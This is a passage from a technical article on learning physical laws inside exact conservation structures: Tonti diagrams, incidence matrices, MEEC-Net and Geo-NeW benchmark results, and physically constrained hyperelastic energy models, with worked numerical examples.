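Fluxes don't have to obey this rule. Adding the same flux to all three connections, in the same direction around the loop, doesn't change how much any node gains, which makes it harder to infer a flux law from the data.

Both patterns are cases of something more general. A cochain is a list of numbers, one for every point, every line, every surface or every volume of a mesh. The coboundary operator turns a cochain into one on elements a dimension higher by adding up the values on each element's boundary, with signs for orientation. The incidence matrix d is the coboundary from points to lines. A second matrix, with a row for each loop, takes lines to surfaces, and for the triangle that row is (1, 1, 1). Two statements hold on every mesh:

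- d applied to a constant is zero, because equal values at the two ends of a line cancel.
- One coboundary followed by the next is zero, because the boundary of a boundary is empty. A path around a surface enters each corner once and leaves it once, so each corner's value cancels. Around a closed volume, each edge borders two faces that count it in opposite directions.

Raising all three nodes by 200 degrees doesn't change the temperature differences between them, so a learned flux law that receives only those differences must give the same fluxes. Real metals conduct differently when they are hot, and to capture this the law needs the temperatures as inputs too.

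### Heat, circuits and springs on one diagram

A Tonti diagram sets these steps out as boxes joined by arrows. For heat, a vertical arrow leads from temperatures to differences, a horizontal one from differences to fluxes, and another vertical one from fluxes to the gains of the nodes. The vertical arrows are topological and the horizontal one is constitutive. Following them in order gives the complete equation,

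gain = −dᵀG d T,

where G holds the conductances. Other theories fill the same boxes with other quantities.

| Place on the diagram | Heat | Electric circuit | Chain of springs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at each node | Temperature | Electric potential | Displacement |
| Difference along each connection | Temperature difference | Voltage | Extension |
| Constitutive relation | Fourier's law | Ohm's law | Hooke's law |
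| Amount on each connection | Heat flux | Current | Tension |
| Balance at each node | Energy | Charge | Momentum |

The numbers from the three-node example also apply to a circuit. With the same conductances, potentials of 100, 60 and 40 volts at the nodes drive a current of 20 amperes along the line. The currents at the middle node sum to zero by Gustav Kirchhoff's current law, and the voltage differences around the loop sum to zero by his voltage law. In a chain of springs, the spring forces on the nodes sum to zero under any spring law, so even an unrealistic law can't accelerate the centre of mass of a free chain.

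The diagram itself came from work on electrical networks. Tonti quotes an account that credits Kirchhoff with the equivalent of incidence matrices in 1847. Between 1944 and 1953, Gabriel Kron, an engineer at General Electric, published papers that represented elastic bodies, fluids and even the Schrödinger equation of quantum mechanics as electric circuits. Tonti regretted that Kron always aimed to reduce these fields to circuits, an approach Tonti found cumbersome. In 1955 the mathematician Paul Roth recognised that the underlying structure belonged to algebraic topology, the branch of mathematics that studies how cells fit together. He used it to prove that the equations of a very general class of networks have a solution. Roth's diagrams covered only steady states. In 1966 Franklin Branin of IBM added changes in time and used a mesh and its dual to extend the scheme from circuits to the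 electromagnetic field, and Tonti began from this work.

Behandish and colleagues put the diagrams in a form a program can manipulate. They label each variable with the dimensions of its space and time elements. Temperature is (0, 1) because one measures it at a point over a time interval, and heat flux is (2, 1) because one measures it through a surface over a time interval. From these labels, the program can determine which operator can connect two variables. The same operator adds up the heat crossing the faces of a cell, the currents at a junction or the torques on a linkage, depending on what the mesh represents.

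Nappo (2021, *European Journal for Philosophy of Science*) uses heat and electricity as an example of a formal analogy, in which temperature and voltage correspond only because they play similar parts in their theories, not because they are alike in themselves. The analogy in the shared diagram is enough to justify reusing the matrix d, but it gives no reason to expect that a flux law that is a straight line for one will be a straight line for the other.

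The analogy with springs is even weaker. If a film of a stretching spring is run backwards, the force and extension still obey Hooke's law, but a reversed film of the rod shows heat moving from the ice to the burner, which Fourier's law forbids. Tonti marks this distinction on his diagrams by recording how each variable behaves when motion reverses. A learned law for heat must therefore ensure that heat never flows towards the hotter node by itself, a requirement that follows from neither the balance equation nor the analogy with springs.

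### Gradient, curl, divergence and the Hodge star

As the cells of a mesh shrink, the coboundary operators turn into the operators of vector calculus. The one from points to lines becomes the gradient, the one from lines to surfaces the curl, and the one from surfaces to volumes the divergence. The rule that successive coboundaries give zero becomes two familiar identities: the curl of a gradient is zero, and so is the divergence of a curl. For heat in a solid, the steps are

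- difference: g = ∇T
- constitutive relation: q = −λg
- balance: ∂u/∂t + ∇·q = s
- constitutive relation: u = ρcT

Here λ is the conductivity, u is the energy stored per unit volume, s is the heat that sources add per unit volume, ρ is the density, and c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram by one degree. We take c to be constant and measure u from zero degrees.

The division is harder to see in this form because a gradient is a difference divided by a distance, which mixes a topological step with a measurement of length. The Hodge star separates the two. It maps a quantity on lines to one on the dual surfaces, and it contains the geometry that d leaves out. If two centres lie a distance ℓ apart and the line between them crosses a boundary of area A at right angles, the star multiplies by A/ℓ. Multiplying by the material constant λ as well gives the conductance, λA/ℓ. Strictly, the star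 contains only the geometry, but modellers often include the material constant in it. If the line crosses at a slant, the flux through the surface generally depends on the differences along several neighbouring lines, so a single number for each connection is not enough.

A learner given only the three-node network can't separate these factors. The left connection might have half the conductance of the right one because it is twice as long, has half the cross-sectional area or is made of a metal that conducts half as well. A graph has connections but no lengths or areas, so Trask's group fit positive weights to data to supply the missing information. These weights work for the system that produced the data, but to predict a rod of a different length, the modeller has to take ℓ and A from the drawing and learn only λ, much as Bernoulli did for stiffness.

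### Is the topological part "non-negotiable"?

Behandish's group calls the conservation laws non-negotiable because, in its view, the properties of space and time directly imply them. This description fits some of the topological part much better than the rest of it.

It is a theorem that applying two successive coboundary operators gives zero, so no experiment could overturn it. Experiment can't overturn a balance with a production term either, because the production term can absorb whatever the other terms leave over. We can write such a balance for entropy, which real processes create, or for the number of rabbits in a field. It becomes a conservation law only if we add the claim that production is zero, which can be false. For example, the products of a nuclear reaction can have less mass than what went in, although chemists long treated mass as conserved. Energy conservation follows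 mathematically if the laws of physics stay the same over time, but physicists have had to test whether they do.

Tonti's description is more cautious than "truism". He notes that a topological equation may be a law, a definition or a description of a special kind of behaviour. The equation for a temperature difference is a definition, while the statement that a fluid moves without local rotation describes only some flows. His example of a law is that an electric charge inside a closed metal shell makes an equal charge appear on the outside, whatever the shell's shape or metal. Both charges are measurable, so their equality is a discovery. In *Finite Formulation of the Electromagnetic Field*, Tonti likewise builds the equations of electromagnetism directly from experimental facts.

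These distinctions matter most when a system is open. Suppose the middle node of the rod contains an unknown heater that supplies 6 joules a second. With the ends held at 100 and 40 degrees, the middle settles at 64. The burner supplies 18 joules a second and the ice removes 24. A modeller who measures the heat flow only at the burner and imposes an exact balance without a source will conclude that 18 joules a second flow along both connections. The fitted conductances are then 18/36 = 0.5, which is right, and 18/24 = 0.75, where the true value is 1. The model fits the temperatures perfectly and conserves heat exactly. But if someone raises the hot end to 160 degrees, it predicts 88 for the middle node, and the real rod settles at 84. Because the balance was imposed as a hard constraint, the error in it became an error in the material law. Here one could find the heater by also measuring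 the flow at the ice, or by setting both ends to the same temperature. It is harder to know what is missing in a lake or a living cell, where heat and matter enter by many routes. An overlooked connection causes a similar error, because it leaves a row out of the incidence matrix.

Averaging causes a different problem, even when the balance is correct. Suppose half the air in a room is at 22 degrees and rises at 1 metre a second, while the other half is at 18 degrees and sinks at the same speed. On average the air is still and its temperature is 20 degrees, yet it carries as much heat upwards as a steady current of 1 metre a second that is 2 degrees warmer than its surroundings. A model that keeps only the averages needs an extra flux in its balance and a rule for calculating it. That rule depends on how the air is moving, so it isn't a property of the air itself, as conductivity is. Fluxes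 of this kind cause much of the difficulty in modelling turbulence.

The PARC group ran into a problem of scale when they analysed ultrasound waves crossing metal samples whose properties varied from place to place. Relations defined over neighbourhoods about 25 grid points wide, in space and time, worked better than strictly local ones. Some of that gain came from smoothing noisy data, but the speed of sound, the material property they recovered, also had to be defined at a particular scale. The choice of cells, which belongs to the topological side, therefore affected what there was to learn on the constitutive side.

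The choice of variables also builds in assumptions. Differences sum to zero around a loop only if they are differences between values at the nodes. Voltages usually are, but when the magnetic field inside a circuit changes, the voltages around it sum to a nonzero value, as Michael Faraday discovered. The phase differences between oscillators that influence one another can also sum to a nonzero value. If three oscillators are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees of their cycles, each is 120 degrees ahead of the last, and the differences around the loop sum to 360. *Phase locking and multistability in the topological Kuramoto model on cell complexes* (2026) extends Kirchhoff's laws to such systems by counting the full turns around each loop. Different counts correspond to different solutions, so a model that forced the sum to zero would exclude some of them.

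Behandish and colleagues allow for part of this. They call the forms of conservation laws "postulated" and the topology "presupposed", which are better words than "non-negotiable" because a modeller has to choose both. They also relaxed Tonti's rule that constitutive relations connect only dual quantities, because some working theories use measured relations that mix topology with geometry. Their program generates many such structures and compares each with the data, so in practice the structure is a hypothesis too.

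## Learning only the flux law inside an exact balance

In 2020, Nathaniel Trask and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories and Tufts University presented a method that learns only the fluxes. They called it data-driven exterior calculus, after the mathematics of cochains and coboundaries. Trask and his colleagues, now mostly at the University of Pennsylvania, have since extended it with conditional neural Whitney forms (2025), Geo-NeW (2026) and MEEC-Net (2026). The 2026 systems can apply what they learned on one shape to another, so they offer a direct test of whether a built-in balance helps a model outside its training data.

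### An equation with one learned term

The methods differ in detail but solve nearly the same equation. For MEEC-Net, Shaffer, Kinch and colleagues (2026), in *A meshfree exterior calculus for generalizable and data-efficient learning of physics*, write it as

ε dᵀM₁d u + dᵀM₁F(u) = M₀f.

Here u lists the values at the nodes, such as temperatures, and d is the incidence matrix from the three-node example. M₁ is the Hodge star (area divided by length for each connection), M₀ holds the volume around each node, and f is the amount that sources add per unit volume. The neural network appears only in F, the list of learned fluxes. The left side adds what leaves each node by ordinary diffusion to what leaves by the learned flux, and this total equals what the sources supply. The modeller fixes ε, the strength of the diffusion, and the network learns the flux in the real material that this diffusion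 doesn't account for.

The learned flux on a connection of length ℓ is

F = ℓ K(ξ),

where K is a small network and ξ stands for its inputs. For heat, these are the average temperature of the two ends and the temperature difference divided by ℓ. M₁ then multiplies by A/ℓ, where A is the area, so the lengths cancel and A × K remains. K therefore gives the flow per unit area as a function of temperature and its gradient, which is a constitutive relation of the same kind as Fourier's rule. The program takes the lengths and areas from the geometry. If a wind carries the heat along, K also receives the wind's velocity along the connection and across it. The same network serves every connection.

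### One step of training

A training step for one example goes like this:

1. Build d from the list of connections, and M₀ and M₁ from the geometry.
2. Guess the node values u and run the flux network on every connection.
3. Add up the flows at each node. The imbalance that remains, G(u, θ), depends on u and on the network's parameters θ.
4. Correct u by Newton's method. This means computing J, the matrix of how fast each imbalance changes with each node value, and solving a linear system for the correction that would remove the imbalance if G were a straight-line function of u. Repeat from step 2 until the imbalance is negligible.
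5. Compare the solution with the data.
6. Work out how the error depends on θ, change θ slightly to reduce it, and go on to the next example.

The parameters affect the error only through the solution. The obvious way to do step 6 would be to nudge each parameter in turn and solve the equation again, thousands of times over. The adjoint method needs only one extra linear solve, however many parameters there are. If the error is half the sum of the squared differences between u and the data, one solves

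Jᵀp = −(u − u_data)

for p, and the gradient of the error is pᵀ ∂G/∂θ.

A rod with one free node is enough to check this by hand. Hold the ends at 100 and 40 degrees, let a known heater supply 30 joules a second to the middle node, and set the fixed conductance of both connections to 0.5. In place of a network, let a single number θ add to that conductance. The balance for the middle temperature T is then

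(0.5 + θ)(2T − 140) = 30.

Suppose the thermometer reads 90 degrees, but the model predicts T = 95 with θ = 0.1. J is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so p = −5/1.2 ≈ −4.17. The imbalance changes with θ at a rate of 2 × 95 − 140 = 50, so the gradient is about −208. Because the gradient is negative, a descent step of 0.0005 times its magnitude raises θ to about 0.20, where the model predicts 91.3 degrees. The prediction matches the reading at θ = 0.25. Without the heater, the middle node would settle at 70 degrees for every θ, so its temperature would give no information about the conductance.

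### Why the equation contains a fixed diffusion term

Step 4 assumes that a solution exists, and preferably only one. A flexible flux law can easily allow several. Suppose there is no heater and the law gives the same heat flow along a connection for a temperature difference of 40 degrees as for 20. The middle node can then be at 80 degrees, with a difference of 20 on one side and 40 on the other, but it can also be at 60 or 70. Newton's method would find one of these solutions, depending on the initial guess.

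The fixed term prevents this if it is large enough. A fixed conductance of 0.5 carries 10 joules a second more at a temperature difference of 40 degrees than at 20. The learned flux would have to fall by 10 over those 20 degrees, or 0.5 per degree, to cancel that increase. If the learned flux always changes by less than 0.5 per degree, the total flux rises with the temperature difference, and only one temperature balances the node.

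The largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input is called its Lipschitz constant. For the full equation, let S = εdᵀM₁d be the diffusion matrix and C the Lipschitz constant of the learned term. There is exactly one solution if

‖S⁻¹‖ C < 1,

where ‖S⁻¹‖ is the most that the diffusion solution can move in response to a disturbance of size 1. The reason is that changing u by 1 changes the learned term by at most C, which moves the diffusion solution by at most ‖S⁻¹‖C. If that product is below 1, each round of correction is smaller than the last, and the rounds converge on a single answer. The 2020 method has an equivalent condition, with the strength of the diffusion set to 1 and a small factor multiplying the network.

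This condition is sufficient but not necessary. A material with a total conductance of 2 needs a learned part of 1.5 per degree, three times the fixed part in the example. That violates the condition, although the rod still has only one solution. Enforcing the condition strictly would therefore exclude materials like this one, unless the modeller also strengthened the diffusion.

In practice, the group hasn't strictly enforced this condition. MEEC-Net's theorem assumes it. Geo-NeW limits the Lipschitz constant of its flux network, but it estimates the limit from a random sample of shapes, so the condition isn't guaranteed for every shape. Its solver still converged in more than 99% of cases for most of training.

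### Penalties and leaks

Physics-informed neural networks, a popular alternative, use soft constraints. Such a network usually represents the solution itself, so it takes a position and returns, for example, the temperature there. Training minimises the misfit to the data plus a weight w, which the modeller must choose, times the violation of a known equation at sampled points.

A small calculation shows why a soft constraint leaks. Suppose that 20 joules a second really flow into and out of the middle node of the rod, but the sensors read 21 in and 19 out. A fit with a penalty minimises

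(q₁ − 21)² + (q₂ − 19)² + w(q₁ − q₂)²,

and the answer is q₁ = 20 + 1/(1 + 2w) and q₂ = 20 − 1/(1 + 2w). With w = 10, about 0.095 joules vanish at the node every second. A larger w shrinks the leak but never closes it. A model that has only one number for the flow through the node gives 20 on both sides.

Whether a leak matters depends on the problem. In *A Structure-Preserving Domain Decomposition Method for Data-Driven Modeling*, Jiang, Actor and colleagues (2024) point out that exact conservation of mass is crucial for flow through underground rock and in thin films of lubricant. In electromagnetism, a simulation whose magnetic field isn't exactly free of sources can predict qualitatively wrong spectra. They grant that penalties are simple to implement and can be used in many kinds of problem.

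A penalty can also be applied to the balance in each mesh cell, whereas an ordinary physics-informed network is penalised for violating the differential equation at separate points. *CoFINN* (2026) trains a network to predict the flow of a compressible gas. The training program uses a formula from conventional gas solvers to compute the flux between neighbouring cells from that prediction, then penalises the imbalance in each cell. The constraint is still soft, because the penalty discourages imbalance without ruling it out.

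In the Trask group's models, whatever leaves one node enters its neighbour, but the balance at each node holds only to a numerical tolerance. Both MEEC-Net and Geo-NeW stop Newton's method once the imbalance at the nodes falls below one part in a million.

### From a fixed graph to new shapes

The 2020 method worked on one graph at a time. Trask's group simulated flow through a square of porous material with a round inclusion on a 50 by 50 mesh, then merged the cells into 9 to 144 larger regions. By fitting weights on the connections between regions, they could match a single solution to machine precision. For a material with a nonlinear response, they added a neural network with two layers of five units and fitted three solutions at once. These experiments showed that the training procedure worked, but they didn't test the model on new shapes.

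In *Structure-Preserving Digital Twins via Conditional Neural Whitney Forms*, Kinch, Shaffer and colleagues (2025) learn the regions too. A transformer divides each point of a fine mesh among a handful of overlapping regions, so a point might belong 70% to one and 30% to another. The program uses these shares to construct Whitney forms, functions that ensure any flux leaving one region enters another. The transformer also receives a condition, such as the direction of a current, and adjusts the regions accordingly. Fewer than ten regions were enough for each of the group's test problems, so the final equation has few unknowns.

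One of these problems was a point charge inside a conducting shell. The true potential is infinite at the charge, and the model's solution could be poor nearby. Its median error over 640 random positions of the charge was 2.05%. Even when the solution was poor, the electric flux through the shell matched the charge to machine precision. As with the bad flux law in the three-node example, the correct total did not show that the field was accurate.

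The most ambitious test modeled the air around a rack of six battery modules, one of which overheats. Kinch's group had only 25 simulations because each took about 86,400 hours of processor time. The learned model reproduced the averaged flow with errors below 10% and captured the onset of turbulence. The paper's speed-up of 3.1 × 10⁸ is the processor time for one simulation divided by one second on a graphics card. The two times come from different hardware, and the first is for a full turbulent simulation while the second is for a model of the averaged flow.

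The battery model has balances for several quantities, including turbulent kinetic energy. A flow constantly creates and destroys this energy, so the turbulent energy balance is a convenient form for the model rather than a known law.

Whitney forms are awkward for large problems because every region can exchange flux with every other, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of regions. Jiang and colleagues dealt with this by training separate models for parts of an object and joining them so that flux is still conserved across the joints.

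The two 2026 systems handle new shapes differently. *Structure-Preserving Learning Improves Geometry Generalization in Neural PDEs* (Shaffer, Koohy and colleagues, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes Geo-NeW. Its transformer takes in a description of the whole shape, then draws the regions and adjusts the flux law to suit. MEEC-Net, from May 2026, needs no mesh. It takes a cloud of points and connects those that lie close together. It then gives each interior point a volume and each connection an area, chosen so that the computed outflow is exact for any flux that varies linearly in space. Its flux law is a single network that doesn't take the shape as input.

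### Why a local law can transfer

Moving a hole in a hot metal plate changes the temperature almost everywhere, but the metal still conducts heat in the same way. A neural operator, a network that maps the shape and boundary values directly to the whole solution, must have learned how the temperature at each point depends on the hole's position. MEEC-Net reuses the same flux law, and the solver computes the effect of the hole for each plate.

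This works only if the new plate gives the flux network inputs similar to those in its training data. A very small hole or a sharp corner can concentrate the flow and produce steeper gradients than any in training, and a hotter burner can raise temperatures above the trained range. Outside that range, K extrapolates like any other network, and the exact balance does not correct its errors. Shaffer and colleagues consider misplaced trust in extrapolation the main risk of MEEC-Net. They advise users to check that the training data cover the inputs and to compare predictions with reliable simulations.

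Their error bound separates the two ways in which the method can go wrong:

‖u − u*‖ ≤ C_stab (C_disc h + C_flux γ).

The left side is the distance between the model's solution u and the true solution u* at the nodes. On the right, h is the spacing of the points, and γ is the flux network's largest error over the trained range of inputs. The first term in the brackets is the discretisation error, which any numerical solver has. The second is the error from the learned flux law, where C_flux converts an error on the connections into an imbalance at the nodes. C_stab converts the imbalance into an error in the solution.

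The group checked this separation with a problem whose flux law they knew. They trained K directly on the law, without solving any equation. They then used K on two shapes with finer and finer spacing, and the error fell roughly with the square of h without retraining.

The abstract describes the bound as independent of the problem's geometry, but this is true only if the constants stay below some ceiling for all the shapes in question. For example, in a long rod held at a fixed temperature only at its ends, the same imbalance per unit length produces a larger temperature error than in a short one. C_stab may also grow as the spacing shrinks, so the theorem alone doesn't prove that reducing the spacing leads to the true solution. In the experiments, finer spacing did reduce the error, which on one problem fell from 0.96% to 0.13% when the group cut the spacing from 0.1 to 0.035.

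### MEEC-Net's results

In their main comparison, Shaffer and colleagues tested MEEC-Net against seven baseline networks that predict the solution directly, giving each model 100 training examples of each problem. Advection–diffusion describes a substance that spreads out while a current carries it along, Darcy flow describes a fluid seeping through porous material, and the elasticity problem describes a stretched plate. In the nonlinear variants, the current or the permeability depends on the solution.

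The training shapes were squares with one round hole of fixed size, centred somewhere on a diagonal. The out-of-distribution shapes had one or two holes of varying size anywhere in the square. The group also changed the direction of the current or the pull, or made the permeability more variable. The table gives the error as a percentage of the size of the true solution.

| Problem | MEEC-Net, in-distribution | Baselines, in-distribution | MEEC-Net, out-of-distribution | Baselines, out-of-distribution |
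|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advection–diffusion | 0.49 | 5.1–27.2 | 1.81 | 40.3–56.5 |
| Darcy flow | 0.56 | 5.1–12.5 | 0.57 | 31.3–48.7 |
| Elasticity | 2.94 | 7.5–12.7 | 2.68 | 12.8–32.4 |
| Nonlinear advection–diffusion | 0.64 | 9.3–31.4 | 1.57 | 41.0–58.0 |
| Nonlinear Darcy flow | 0.53 | 5.5–14.0 | 0.71 | 26.5–48.4 |

MEEC-Net's errors hardly rose on the new shapes, and on elasticity they fell slightly. This is strong evidence that a learned local law can transfer to new shapes, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar physics, because a problem can be new as a whole while the flux network's inputs are familiar. When the current turns, a neural operator has to handle a direction it wasn't trained on. But the connections in a cloud of points run in every direction, so K has already been trained on the new current's components along some of them. The group plotted K's inputs for a familiar and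 an unfamiliar problem and found similar distributions.

The test equations also suit the method. Each describes a steady balance whose flux depends only on the value and gradient at a point and on properties, such as permeability, that the model receives as inputs. Flux laws of this kind are exactly what MEEC-Net can represent, so it can't capture a flux that depends on conditions some distance away, as the flux from averaged turbulence may.

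A hundred examples is also very few for the baselines, which had errors of at least 5% even on familiar shapes. Networks of the same kind had errors below 1% on several of the benchmarks used for Geo-NeW, but those were different problems with at least 1,000 training examples. Shaffer's group accept that direct prediction may be better when data are plentiful.

In a more extreme test, they trained MEEC-Net on a single solution of the advection–diffusion equation. The model remained accurate when they changed the direction of the current, moved the obstacle or altered the value on its boundary. The baselines could fit the training example but gave no useful predictions beyond it. Strictly, circulating flows prevent one solution from determining the flux. But a typical cloud in these experiments has about 1,070 points, each with at least eight neighbours, so a single solution gives the flux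 network more than 4,000 connections to learn from.

The closest test to engineering practice used SimJEB, a collection of 381 jet-engine brackets submitted to a design competition. The group trained models on 1 to 50 brackets and predicted how 20 others would deform under a vertical load. MEEC-Net did better than all the baselines when there were few training examples. Methods with competitive results on similar problems typically need about 2,000 examples, many of them synthetic, to reach errors of 20 to 30%. The brackets have much more complicated shapes than a square with holes, but their material law is still simple because the simulations that supplied the data assumed linear elasticity.

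MEEC-Net trades speed for accuracy. It took about 18 milliseconds for each advection–diffusion prediction, which is 10 to 100 times as long as the baselines and comparable to a conventional solver. It is therefore useful for extracting an unknown law from data, but an engineer who already knows the law would gain little by replacing the solver with it.

### Geo-NeW's mixed results

Shaffer and colleagues gave Geo-NeW a harder extrapolation test. They trained it on steady flow through a unit square with up to three round obstacles, then tested it on channels that were up to five times as long and could have six obstacles, square obstacles or a sloping step. Geo-NeW's error was 42.2%, against 83 to 92% for the baselines. A model that predicted zero everywhere would score 100%, so the baselines' predictions were almost useless. An error of 42% is also far too large for design work.

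The extra length seems to have caused most of the error. When the length was kept at 1 and the other changes remained, Geo-NeW's error was 7.87% and the best baseline's was 13.1%. The baselines receive the coordinates of each point, and in a longer channel many coordinates lie outside the training range. When the group rescaled the channel to fit the original square, one baseline improved but predicted flow around obstacles that weren't there.

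Geo-NeW's larger errors may also come from its design. Its flux law depends on a learned description of the whole shape, so an unfamiliar shape can change the law itself. MEEC-Net avoids this by not giving the shape to its flux network. The two systems haven't been tested on the same flow problem, so the effect of this difference is uncertain.

On familiar shapes, Geo-NeW was more accurate than other models in some tests and less accurate in others. For flow in curved pipes, its error was 0.11%, against 0.38% for the best earlier network. But for air flowing past a wing section, its error was 0.82%, twice that of the best unconstrained model, and for flow past four obstacles it was 1.10%, against 0.63%. Unconstrained networks can therefore be more accurate when the test cases resemble a large training set.

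The wing benchmark's target is the Mach number, the speed of the air relative to the speed of sound. A possible explanation for the wing result is that Geo-NeW imposed a balance on this number, which isn't a conserved quantity. However, Geo-NeW also imposed a balance on a measure of stress in the elasticity benchmark, which isn't conserved either, and had the lowest error there, 0.35% against 0.50%.

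Shaffer's group also compared Geo-NeW with an ordinary network that had the same encoder, on familiar flow problems. The ordinary network's error was 8.8% when it received only a cloud of points and 7.2% when it also received features computed from the mesh. Geo-NeW's error with those features was 5.2%. The better description of the shape thus accounted for a little under half of the improvement, and the built-in structure for the rest.

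Geo-NeW has a much larger speed advantage over a conventional solver than MEEC-Net does, because it solves for only a few regions. It took 5 to 8 milliseconds on a graphics card, while the commercial program that generated the data took about 640 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

### Time-dependent problems and outside tests

Both 2026 systems handle only steady states. Kinch and colleagues had earlier modelled a changing system, a shock wave travelling through gas in a tube, by treating time as another dimension of space. This turned the whole history into a single steady problem. The method needs no step-by-step simulation, but the trained model covers only a fixed stretch of time.

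Other researchers have built learned fluxes into models that step forward in time. *FluxNet* (2026) describes two earlier examples, FINN and FluxGNN. Both learn the rate of flow between neighbouring cells and use it to update each cell. Such models usually have to take short steps, because material can't safely cross several cells at once. FluxNet instead learns the total amount that moves between cells in a wider neighbourhood during a longer step. In *Hypernetwork-Conditioned WENO5 Conservative-Form CNNs for One-Dimensional Conservation Laws* (2026), a learned flux kept the total constant almost to machine precision in problems with shocks, and the tests included finer meshes than any in training.

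FINN and FluxGNN came from outside Trask's group, so the general idea has independent support, but the results for MEEC-Net and Geo-NeW come only from his group. Trask is an author of the papers on all four methods, and his group chose the test problems and ran many of the baselines. *Structure-Preserving Neural Surrogates with Tractable Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds uncertainty estimates to a model with learned regions, but no outside group is known to have tested MEEC-Net or Geo-NeW. In a useful test, specialists would tune the baselines and the data would come from measurements, where nobody knows in advance whether the flux depends only on local conditions.

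## Learning how solid materials respond

The division between balance and material law applies to a solid body in three dimensions as it does to a chain of springs. Stress, the force per unit area between neighbouring parts of the body, takes the place of heat flux. In a body at rest, the forces on every small piece must balance, whether the body is rubber or steel. The material law, or constitutive relation, gives the stress from the strain, which is the local change of shape.

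This relation is harder to learn than a law for heat flow because it has more inputs and outputs. The deformation gradient F is a 3 × 3 matrix that maps a short line in the undeformed material to the same line after deformation, and the stress P is another 3 × 3 matrix. Linka and Kuhl (2022) point out in *A new family of Constitutive Artificial Neural Networks towards automated model discovery* that one could train an ordinary network to map the nine numbers in F to the nine in P. A solver could still balance the forces exactly, just as it conserved heat under a bad flux law, but the network might describe a material that can't exist.

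### Restrictions on the stress law

An elastic material can't create energy. It stores an energy ψ per unit volume that depends only on its present deformation, and the stress is the derivative of that energy with respect to the deformation gradient F, P = ∂ψ/∂F. Suppose a learned law predicts that a rubber sheet pulls harder lengthwise when it is also stretched sideways, but that its sideways pull doesn't depend on its length. Under this law, the sheet could be stretched lengthwise, then sideways, then allowed to shorten lengthwise while it pulls harder, and finally allowed to relax sideways. Each cycle would return more work than it took. In *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) test for this error by computing the net work a law predicts around closed loops of deformation.

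The law must also be independent of the observer. For any rotation Q, ψ(QF) = ψ(F), because turning a stretched strip changes the entries of F but doesn't stretch the strip further. This rules out a law under which rubber becomes stiffer when the testing machine lies on its side. A network trained only on vertical pulls could easily learn such a law.

Material symmetry requires ψ(FQᵀ) = ψ(F), where Q rotates the material before it deforms. For an isotropic material, which responds alike in all directions, this holds for every rotation, so strips cut from the sheet at any angle respond the same way. Skin is stiffer along its collagen fibres, so the condition holds only for rotations about the fibre direction and for reflections that map the fibres onto themselves. Unlike independence of the observer, symmetry is an assumption about a particular material and can be wrong. For example, an isotropic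 law can't represent the difference between pulling skin along its fibres and across them, however much data it is fitted to.

An energy is polyconvex if it equals some convex function of F, its cofactors and its determinant, which describe how lengths, areas and volumes change. A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. With a polyconvex energy, a uniformly stretched block cannot lower its energy by splitting into ever finer bands of larger and smaller strain. If the energy also grows fast enough at extreme strains, polyconvexity guarantees that the equations for the whole body have a solution.

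Polyconvexity is a sufficient condition for a well-behaved model, but it isn't a law of nature, and requiring it can exclude models that people use. The Isihara model of rubber, for example, comes from the statistics of polymer chains, but its version for compressible solids has a term that isn't polyconvex. *CANN-EUCLID* (Alheit, Kumar and Peirlinck, 2026) built polyconvexity into its learner, so the learner couldn't recover this term and used a similar one instead, which gave nearly the same stresses in the paper's tests.

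Modellers usually add simpler conditions: the undeformed material has zero energy and zero stress, the energy is never negative, and the energy becomes infinite if the volume shrinks to zero or grows without limit.

### Learning an energy instead of a stress

A network that computes the energy can satisfy most of these restrictions at once. For an isotropic material, the calculation has four steps:

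1. Compute C = FᵀF. A rotation of the deformed body drops out, because (QF)ᵀ(QF) = FᵀQᵀQF = FᵀF.
2. Reduce C to its invariants, numbers that don't depend on the choice of axes.
3. Let the network compute ψ from the invariants.
4. Differentiate ψ to get the stress.

Step 1 makes the law independent of the observer, step 2 makes it isotropic, and step 4 prevents it from creating energy. For a block that stretches by factors λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ along three perpendicular directions, the invariants are

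- I₁ = λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃²
- I₂ = λ₁²λ₂² + λ₂²λ₃² + λ₃²λ₁²
- I₃ = λ₁²λ₂²λ₃²

I₁ adds up the squared changes in length, I₂ does the same for the areas of the faces, and I₃ is the squared change in volume. Rubber hardly changes volume, so modellers often fix I₃ at 1. The network then has two inputs instead of nine, so it needs much less data.

Polyconvexity is harder to guarantee. Linka and Kuhl apply convex, increasing functions to I₁ − 3 and I₂ − 3 separately and add the results with nonnegative weights. They don't let the network multiply the two invariants, because a product of convex functions often isn't convex.

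### Two laws that agree in one test

One of the simplest energies of this kind is

ψ = C₁(I₁ − 3) + C₂(I₂ − 3),

where C₁ and C₂ are constants to fit. If someone pulls a strip to λ times its length, its other two sides shrink by a factor of 1/√λ to keep the volume constant. Then I₁ = λ² + 2/λ and I₂ = 2λ + 1/λ². Only the pulling force does work, so the stress (the force divided by the original area) is the derivative of ψ with respect to λ:

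P = 2(λ − λ⁻²)(C₁ + C₂/λ).

In an equibiaxial test, the machine stretches a sheet by λ in both directions and the thickness shrinks by a factor of 1/λ². Two equal pulls now share the work, so each stress is half the derivative:

P = 2(λ − λ⁻⁵)(C₁ + C₂λ²).

The table compares two choices of the constants, with all stresses in megapascals (MPa).

| C₁, C₂ | Tension, λ = 1.5 | Tension, λ = 2 | Tension, λ = 3 | Equibiaxial, λ = 2 |
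|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0 | 1.06 | 1.75 | 2.89 | 1.97 |
| 0, 1 | 1.41 | 1.75 | 1.93 | 15.75 |

Measuring only the tension at λ = 2 wouldn't distinguish these laws, but their predictions for the equibiaxial test differ by a factor of eight. This is because doubling a sheet in both directions quadruples its area, and I₂ depends strongly on area. A second kind of test is still needed even with the built-in structure, since both laws are independent of the observer, isotropic and polyconvex, and neither creates energy.

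In tension, these two laws agree only in the unstretched state and at λ = 2, so a complete tension curve would distinguish them. But more points from the same kind of test don't always help. A pure shear test stretches a wide sheet while keeping its width fixed, and the stress along the pull is 2(λ − λ⁻³)(C₁ + C₂). This stress depends only on the sum of the constants, so the laws (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) would give the same stress at every stretch.

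### Constitutive neural networks

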